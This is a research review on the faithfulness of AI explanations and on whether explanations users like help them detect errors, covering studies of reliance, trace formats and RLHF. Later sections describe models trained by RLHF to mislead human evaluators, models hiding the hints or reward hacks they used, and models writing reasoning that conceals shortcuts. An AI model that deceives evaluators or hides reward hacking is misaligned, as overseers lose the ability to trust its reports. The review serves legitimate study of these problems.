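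These models had learned to write traces that did not support their answers, so the stated fact presumably did not produce the answer. However, they learned this from deliberately wrong traces, which ordinary reasoning models are not trained on. The example shows that a model can give an answer that its trace does not support, but not how often this happens in the products people use.

### Deliberately false explanations

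Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, varied the explanation more directly. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to finalize a headline. The assistant's responses came in 11 styles. Some had no explanation, some explained the headline before or after giving it, and some came from a prompt telling the model to give a deliberately false explanation.

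Participants first rated each response individually for whether it made sense, whether it helped them decide on a headline and whether they trusted the assistant. Most ratings were favourable, averaging close to 4 out of 5. The style of the response made no significant difference to any of the three ratings (p = 0.92 for usefulness).

Participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. They ranked responses with an explanation clearly above one that only claimed the assistant had thought carefully, and the deliberately false explanations clearly below the ordinary ones.

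Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading explanations when they have something to compare them with, but not when they see one alone. If so, users would often miss misleading explanations, because chatbots usually show a single response. Evaluation results would also depend on whether raters score responses one at a time or choose between them.

But the false explanations may have been worse in other ways. A model that has to invent a false reason for a headline may produce something irrelevant or odd, and participants said irrelevant information lowered their trust. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary explanations reflected the model's actual reasoning, and they did not test this. The experiment therefore compared normal explanations with deliberately strange ones. It did not test whether side-by-side comparison would help people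 detect an explanation that is convincing, relevant and unfaithful, which is the more common danger.

### Evidence that faithfulness and ratings go together

Yeo and colleagues, however, found a positive correlation between their activation-patching scores and plausibility on both tasks they examined, which were deciding what follows from a sentence and judging whether a statement makes sense. They tested the three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without chat training.

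GPT-4o, rather than users, rated plausibility here. It scored each explanation against six statements, including that the explanation was easy to understand, had enough detail and accurately described how the model works. GPT-4o had no information about what happened inside the model, so it could not check the last statement. It did have human-written explanations for reference, which would favour explanations that resembled them.

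Another problem is that the comparison is between models. The larger, chat-trained ones are better at most things, so they could score well on both measures even if faithfulness and plausibility were otherwise unrelated. In the published scores for the six models, the activation-patching score correlated with accuracy at 0.98 on the sentence task and 0.85 on the task about statements. The finding may therefore mean only that better models give better explanations. When Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same question, they found almost no correlation between plausibility and how well an explanation predicted the model's answers.

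With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. The correlation may also not hold for other faithfulness tests, because, as Sun points out, they capture different notions of faithfulness.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) collected ratings from people in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*. They took a trace from one model, removed any statement of the final answer and gave the rest to other models. The trace counted as consistent across models if the other models then reached the same answer. On medical calculations, sharing a trace this way raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%.

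Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated traces for some of these problems on how clear they were, how easy they were to follow and how confident the reader felt of understanding them. They also ranked the traces from most to least understandable. Traces that were more consistent across models tended to get higher ratings, and consistency predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. Pal and colleagues advise caution because the correlation is based on only four ways of producing a trace.

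They describe consistency as related to faithfulness but different from it. Consistency also includes cases in which a trace leads every model to the same wrong answer. A trace can also lead other models to the right answer without describing what the first model did. For example, a trace that adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would lead almost any model to 95, but Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used another method.

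The trace that people ranked highest combined the output of several models. Two models proposed each short piece, and a third chose the proposal it rated most likely. The result did not record any single model's reasoning, so it could not be faithful to it, yet people found it easier to understand than the trace that either of the two tested models wrote alone.

A related training experiment suggests some connection between reasoning that is easy to follow and reasoning that is faithful. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning traces short, had other models continue them, and rewarded the first model when the others reached the same answer. They then tested it with planted hints on four sets of reasoning questions. After this training, the models disclosed more often that a hint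 had changed their answer, by an average of 4.1 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 3.7 for Phi-4. Disclosure rose on all four sets for both models.

The reward didn't involve hints, so the improvement is a side effect of making traces easier for other models to follow, and it is modest. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded disclosure directly, disclosure rose by about 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 9 for Phi-4. They identified disclosures by searching for particular words, and no users rated the traces. Training the models only to write traces that were easy to follow lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 for Phi-4, though adding separate training on correct answers more than made up for this on average.

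## Do explanations that users like help them catch wrong answers?

An explanation that users like could be useful even if it is unfaithful, as long as it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when users accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

Researchers often measure reliance by how often users agree with the model, but agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. In this invented example, a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on half of them. Rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one.

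| What the user sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | User correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 60% |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 60% |
| Answer with an explanation that exposes errors | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% |

With the persuasive explanation, the user accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. If the model were right on 90 questions and the user accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers, the explanation would raise the user's accuracy from 60% to 76%. But the user would be no better at spotting errors, and could have scored 90% by accepting every answer.

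*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore sets a higher standard, complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether each AI answer turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it errs. And rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. In their example, Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, and both can always tell whether an AI that is right 10% of the time has made a mistake. With its help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake only 55%, although they rely on it equally well.

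### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. Participants saw a fictional chatbot's response to each question, and the chatbot was right half the time. The response could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last two columns below are averages over right and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures.

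| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User correct | Rated justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

Adding an explanation doubled the rating for how well the response justified its answer. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so there may have been no real gain. Explanations made people accept more right answers, but they also raised acceptance of wrong ones by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them. Sources alone received a much lower rating than an explanation, but they raised acceptance of right answers and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points.

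Accuracy was low throughout because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Many participants probably started out believing the wrong answer, so an explanation that agreed with them could easily persuade them. The experiment also tested sources under favorable conditions, because the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. A page that repeated the model's mistake would hardly have helped participants catch it.

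Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened one for about a quarter of the responses that had them. In the citation trial by Ding and colleagues, people checked even less often, hovering over a citation for a tenth of the answers. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. Even after opening a source, participants went along with 63% of the wrong answers.

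Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference. The contradictory explanations still averaged 5.13 out of 7 for justification, nearly as high as the 5.59 for consistent ones, so the ratings alone would give an evaluator little reason to suspect a contradiction.

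### Longer, surer and more appealing

Length helps make an explanation convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o for answers to exam and trivia questions, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

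For the exam questions, the researchers fixed the answer before prompting the model to explain it, so asking for a longer explanation could not make the answer more likely to be right. Readers were therefore wrong to treat a longer explanation as evidence that the answer was correct.

Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps between people and models. A model assigns its answer a probability that ordinary users don't see. The calibration gap is the difference between that probability and the confidence of people who have read the explanation. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than people do. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's wording matched the model's probability, opening with an expression of doubt when the probability was low. Users can thus benefit from a faithful report of uncertainty without learning anything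 else about how the model reached its answer.

Wording can also mislead users. In *Seeing the reasoning*, a study of 68 people, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that expressions of certainty raised trust and made people more likely to take the AI's advice, while expressions of doubt had the opposite effect. Correct reasoning also increased both, so people weren't responding only to tone. But confident wording helps users only if confidently worded answers are more often correct.

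In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people work through ten logical reasoning problems of the kind used for US law school admission. One group saw only the AI's answers, one saw full reasoning traces before the answers, and one saw short summaries of the reasoning with the answers. The researchers chose the problems so that the models got exactly five right.

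| Group | People | Solved | Thought they had solved | Overestimate | Trust (1–5) | Appeal (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 187 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 | 0.73 |
| Full trace | 183 | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 | 1.32 |
| Summary | 189 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 | 1.31 |

"Appeal" is a rating of how interesting and exciting the system was to use. The cleanest comparison is between people who saw only answers and people who saw summaries, because both groups used GPT-5. Those who saw summaries trusted the system more and found it much more appealing, but they didn't solve more problems.

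People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than either other group. They used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces, and they had to press a button to see the final answer. Either difference could have lowered their scores. They still rated the reasoning's usefulness at 79 out of 100 on average, no lower than the group that saw summaries did.

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that appeal, rather than trust, links traces to overestimation. Their mediation analysis estimated how much of the trace's effect on overestimation ran through each measure. Seeing the full trace raised appeal by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people with equal trust, an extra standard deviation of appeal went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying these gives an estimated effect through appeal of about 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval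 0.02 to 0.13). The effect through trust was not significant.

This effect is small, at roughly 0.14 of a problem out of ten, whereas the full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 more than the answer-only group. Trust and appeal were also hard to separate, since they correlated at 0.65 and the path through trust was significant when the researchers tested it without appeal. The researchers did not randomize appeal, and participants rated the system after finishing the problems, so those who felt they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

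The table suggests a simpler explanation for the extra overestimation, which is that people who saw full traces did worse without noticing. They thought they had solved 7.91 problems, almost exactly the same number as the answer-only group thought they had solved.

### The formats people prefer

Traces can also be laid out in different ways. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning in six formats:

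- **Direct answer** has no request for reasoning.
- **Plain steps** come from asking the model to think step by step.
- **Majority vote** samples five attempts and shows one that reached the most common answer, with the level of agreement.
- **Plan first** sets out a plan and then carries it out.
- **Subproblems** breaks the question into smaller ones and solves them in order.
- **Template** fills in a general solution pattern taken from earlier problems.

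The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then inserted one mistake into some of the traces. Fifty participants looked for mistakes, rated the traces and chose a favourite format. A false alarm means reporting a mistake in a correct trace.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted mistakes located | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
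|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan first | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations built around plans or subproblems, but are better at checking explanations written as plain steps. The two structured formats together got 48% of the votes. People who read plain steps found nearly every planted mistake and raised the fewest false alarms.

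The mismatch is weaker than it sounds. Plan first beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11, and subproblems, which tied with plain steps in the vote, was almost as good for locating mistakes. Each participant searched only one trace per format, so the false-alarm rates come from few cases. The percentages are consistent with two false alarms in 26 correct traces for plain steps and five in 24 for subproblems, a difference that could easily be chance. The 38-point gap between plain steps and plan first in locating mistakes is too large to dismiss as chance.

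Asking participants about a specific task seems to have produced better information than asking for an overall favourite. They rated the plain steps format highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on the reasoning, and more of them picked it than any other format as the best for detecting errors. The subproblems format got the most votes for locating errors, and participants did locate errors well with it.

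The test also differs from ordinary use. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some correct and some altered, so they could find a mistake by remembering a correct version. Finding a planted error in a few lines of arithmetic is also easier than noticing that a model has misunderstood the question.

### Well-rated narratives that don't improve decisions

Companies also use language models to describe the outputs of other prediction systems. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions. A small statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from recent consumption, the time of year and public holidays. A standard method based on Shapley values then calculated how much each input contributed to the forecast, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 turned these contributions into a short narrative. In an earlier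 study, automatic graders had given narratives from these two models average scores of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also acted as the readers, so no people took part in the decisions. The two models made 2,730 judgements on 60 weeks of forecasts. In the main comparisons, they already had the forecast, the inputs and the Shapley values, so the narrative was the only addition.

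| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learn from five past examples, then estimate the error | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

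None of the changes in the first three rows was statistically significant, though the experiments were too small to exclude modest benefits. In a control experiment, the readers sometimes got a narrative written for a different week. They estimated the error about equally well with the right narrative (47.9%), the wrong one (45.8%) and none (45.0%). Both narratives raised average confidence only slightly, from 3.81 out of 5 with none to 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one.

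Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs by making past consumption implausibly low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. The forecasting model processed these numbers as usual, and the narratives described what had driven its forecasts. With a narrative, readers caught half as many bad forecasts as they did without one. They also accepted slightly more good ones, so they had become more willing to accept any forecast, much like the invented user with the persuasive explanation.

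These narratives were faithful, at least to the calculated contributions. The fault was in the data, and a fluent account of how the model had used the data did not reveal it. No one has tested whether human readers would react the same way.

### Does the explanation make the answer easier to check?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that so many explanations fail to improve decisions because they don't make this easier. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit and draws it. Finding a path takes a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. The user can accept the answers that pass and spend time only on those that fail, which is useful even if the AI is less accurate than the user.

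The same drawing can be useless for a different question. If the maze has three exits and the AI recommends one as the nearest, a path to that exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that users would benefit if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. Even in the simple maze, a drawing can confirm that a path exists but can't rule one out, because a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that every other route is blocked.

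They contrast this with highlighted words in a film review. Highlighting "the special effects wowed me" may show why a model called the review positive, but the reader has to read the whole review to find out that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. When someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to settle the question.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments on AI advice. In all five that they classify as letting people verify the AI's answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three the pair did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were published, and whether an experiment allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. Microsoft's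 design guidance *Verification-focused explanations* takes up the idea, recommending explanations that help users verify answers to visual reasoning and factual questions. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

The theory fits the results of the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Sources gave people something to check and made them less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations mostly gave them more reasons to agree. In a preliminary study with 16 people, the same researchers recorded 11 cases in which someone ended up rejecting a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of them the person had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer found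 the mistake by checking a source.

The electricity narratives also fit the theory, since they restated numbers the readers already had. So do the law school problems, where finding the flaw in an argument is about as much work as solving the problem. But a trace does contain steps that a reader could check, and if it had helped, someone could have counted that as support too. The formats tested by Lim and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Plan first and subproblems both lay out checkable steps, yet people located far more mistakes with subproblems, and the theory doesn't predict which would do better. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how long each explanation takes to check before measuring whether it improves decisions.

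Verification also requires a reader who knows enough to recognize a correct solution, which can't be assumed of the high-school graduates to whom Palod and colleagues gave engineering entrance problems. The reader also has to make the effort to check. The explanation about Brazil contained everything needed to refute it, but most people who saw a self-contradictory explanation still accepted the answer.

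The improvement that Steyvers and colleagues got by changing the wording is harder to fit into the theory. An opening that admits doubt tells people which answers to check, but doesn't let them verify those answers. Fok and Weld treat displaying the AI's confidence as an alternative to explanation, and say that most explanations do no better.

### When faithfulness helps and when it doesn't

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. A person may reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how the person reached the answer, but if it is a valid proof, it shows that the answer is right. Similarly, Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 confirms the sum but doesn't describe how Claude reached it.

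Even an unfaithful explanation can help readers catch a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues produced their explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, so the one about Brazil did not show how a model had reached its answer. It still helped some readers catch the error because it included two population figures that they could divide.

A faithful explanation can fail to help users catch a wrong answer. It may be too long or technical to use, like a list of every weight in a large statistical model. It may give a sensible reason for a wrong answer, as the highlights in the film review do. Or the mistake may be in something the explanation relies on, such as the corrupted electricity data.

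Faithfulness matters more when the system's actual reason can reveal the error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good grounds to distrust the diagnosis. An unfaithful explanation that pointed to a plausible shadow inside the lung would hide the problem. Even with a faithful explanation, the doctor still has to read the scan, because the patient may still have cancer.

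Fok and Weld limit their argument to isolated decisions, and accept that faithful explanations can help people debug a system, audit it or learn over time where they can trust it. For example, a hospital that found the same mark highlighted in scan after scan would want to stop using the system, even if it had diagnosed some of those patients correctly.

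## Does training on people's approval make explanations less faithful?

Developers use people's preferences to train models as well as to compare them. If readers favour convincing explanations that misdescribe the model, training could produce more of them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. People see pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
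2. Developers fit a reward model, a second language model that gives each response a score, so that differences in score predict those choices.
3. They train the original model to write responses that score highly.

The second stage normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, where d is now the difference between two responses' scores. The reward model can then score millions of new responses that no person has read.

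### How a mild preference grows

In an analysis of votes on the public site Search Arena, supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient. In an invented example, a reward model fitted to similar votes might add 0.3 points for every citation, supporting or irrelevant, while one fitted to stricter voters' choices might deduct 0.3 points for each irrelevant citation.

| Answer | Score, lenient voters | Chance of beating the first answer | Score, strict voters | Chance of beating the first answer |
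|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 supporting citations | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | – |
| 5 supporting citations | 1.5 | 65% | 1.5 | 65% |
| 3 supporting and 2 irrelevant citations | 1.5 | 65% | 0.3 | 35% |

The lenient voters reward two irrelevant citations as much as two supporting ones. Almost any page can serve as an irrelevant citation, so adding them is probably the easier way for a model to raise its score.

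Training can also turn a modest preference into a habit. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and in theory the best compromise between score and drift is:

*New probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)*

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on models that endorse users' false beliefs, uses β for the strength of the optimization. Suppose the model can give only the first or third answer in the table, and initially gives the third 10% of the time. Under the lenient reward model, that share rises to 17% if β is 1 and to 69% if β is 5, although the voters' preference does not change.

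A reward model that can read the cited pages could learn to recognize irrelevant citations, but faithfulness is harder to reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model works from the generated text alone, so it cannot distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a rationalization written to fit it.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

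*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on RLHF and misleading answers. The models, which are now old, had about 7 billion parameters and were given two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice between two options. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

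Wen and colleagues trained two versions for the questions. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

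People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs they misjudged. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
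|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models hardly became more accurate. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported its answer with invented quotations and economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program for the same problem.

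### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), had been cut to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it had no way to recognize the right answer, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high score.

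Chandna and colleagues then restored the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the reward model based on public votes. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt also made a difference.

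Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators and reran only one of the three setups. They point out that, in the programming task, training cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The original paper's first author replied that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues say those judges had other aids that the reward model lacked.

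The rerun doesn't change the finding that the original evaluators made more mistakes after training. But the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would let the model read the passage. It is better evidence of what can happen when the reward depends on an argument that the reward model can't check. This is normally the case for faithfulness, because developers don't usually give a reward model any record of how the answer was produced.

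Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from feedback by hired annotators.

### Persuasive answers and unfaithful explanations

Other studies find that training for approval or persuasion produces misleading text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. On Marketplace, one of the benchmarks, RLHF also made unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language substantially more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

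These studies measure whether the text misleads people about the subject, not whether it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A model that invents a statistic may still have chosen its answer for the reason it gives.

In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time after training on the shortened passages, whatever the question. This suggests that its explanations were unfaithful, since its arguments about the passage can hardly have been the reason for its choices. But the original model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF, so RLHF made this problem worse but did not create it.

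### Rewards for leaving out the real reason

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) provide more direct evidence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts containing a clue it was not supposed to use. In one task, the prompt for an algebra problem included the worked solution. In the other, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, with instructions not to rely on stereotypes.

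The reward model tended to give lower scores to responses that mentioned using the forbidden solution than to equally correct responses that didn't. A model could therefore get a higher score by using the solution and not mentioning it in the explanation.

For each prompt, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses, had a reward model rank them, and trained the language model to favour the top-ranked response over the bottom-ranked one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the clue suggested without mentioning the clue, then gave a different answer when they removed the clue. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations when the model's answer was the majority choice among 16 samples.

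| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Smaller reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| Smaller reward model, with warnings | 33.6% | 2.4% |
| Larger reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Larger reward model, with warnings | 35.2% | 7.5% |

Without the warnings, training made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the pronoun task with the smaller reward model, where they became less common. The effect on algebra was much weaker when the model always chose its most probable next word, rising from 24.8% to 25.7% or 27.2%.

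The researchers used the warnings to try to reduce unfaithful explanations. If removing the clue changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the clue, before scoring the response with the reward model. This cut unfaithful explanations sharply on the pronoun task, to below the level before training, but had almost no effect on algebra. A version that added the warning only when the model had also given the clue's answer did slightly better on algebra, at 31.6% and 32.5%.

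A model can give more unfaithful explanations even while disclosing more often, because it may also have more to disclose. When Ferreira and colleagues had the larger reward model pick the best of 16 responses without further training, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and mentions of stereotypes rose from 23.3% to 30.3%. On algebra, however, mentions of the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7% while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%.

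In that experiment, the prompt forbade using the clue, so it made sense for a reward model to penalize a response that admitted using it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a similar preference even when the prompt didn't forbid using the clue. They collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the hint behind it. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, preferred the unfaithful response 63% of the time for a Gemini reasoning model and 71% for a Qwen one. Some of the hints came with an instruction not to be swayed by them, but the preference remained strong for hints without one, such as a professor's opinion.

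Choosing the shorter response picked the unfaithful one even more often, in 69% to 82% of cases. A developer who rewards brevity could therefore reduce disclosure unintentionally. This may depend on the model, since the traces that omitted the hint were longer in the earlier hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning without using human preferences. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

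*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures imply that the model discussed its hacks much less but still mentioned most of them. If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the fall in the number of hacks a reader could have spotted from the trace.

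In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the runs were small.

The pressure here came from a grading penalty, not user approval, but it shows how optimizing the text of an explanation can go wrong. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, and leaving it out of the explanation was often sufficient. User ratings could have the same effect if people gave lower ratings to explanations that revealed something unwelcome.

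Even a penalty unrelated to shortcuts may reduce faithfulness. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models penalized for drifting from their original behaviour learned to reward hack but wrote reasoning about genuinely solving the problem. That reasoning presumably resembled what the original model would have written.

### Training for support and faithfulness

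Developers can also reward the properties they want. For citations, a program can set the reward by comparing each claim with its source. Gao and colleagues improved citation support just by using such a checker to choose answers, though nearly half of the apparent gain came from exploiting the checker's mistakes. The reward also has to cover citations, since Khan and Bhuyan found no detectable improvement in search agents whose training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right passage.

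Training for simulatability or disclosure has had mixed results. The explanations that Karvonen and colleagues trained misled strong predictors. Sivakumaran and colleagues got models to disclose hints more often by rewarding disclosure directly, but they did not have users rate the traces.

Sun's thesis does include human judgements. It presents two methods that identify which parts of the input influenced the model's prediction, then use them to shape the explanation. The first, G-TEx, encodes these parts as a graph and trains the model to write explanations from it. The second, CLUE, needs no training. It looks for related phrases in a claim and the evidence, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County", and guides the model to explain its uncertainty by pointing out where the phrases agree or conflict.

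G-TEx and CLUE both produced more faithful explanations. Sun tested G-TEx by inserting words into the input and CLUE by measuring how changes to the input affected the model's uncertainty. Human evaluators generally found the explanations less redundant, better overall and more helpful. A model can pass the inserted-word test by repeating the whole question, but evaluators would be unlikely to rate such explanations less redundant, so repetition probably doesn't explain the gain in faithfulness.

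These results show that faithfulness and approval can rise together, but not that people reward explanations for being faithful. Neither method used ratings as a training signal, and evaluators may instead have liked the references to specific evidence. When Sun and colleagues trained models on various faithfulness tests, some tests made the trace visibly more consistent with the answer, while others changed the text in ways that readers would find harder to notice and therefore to reward.

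### Is there a trade-off?

None of these experiments trained a model on users' ratings of its explanations and measured faithfulness before and after. Ferreira and colleagues came closest, using reward models that other developers had fitted to preference data. Their results show that a trade-off can occur, but it depended on the reward model and the task, and both tasks gave the model an incentive to leave something out of its explanation.

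That condition probably matters a great deal. When a model relied on a relevant passage, saying so doesn't reduce readers' approval and may increase it. Approval and faithfulness conflict when the true explanation is unwelcome, for instance because the model followed a stereotype, copied a solution or guessed. Auditors most need a faithful explanation in those cases, so even a small average loss of faithfulness could be serious.

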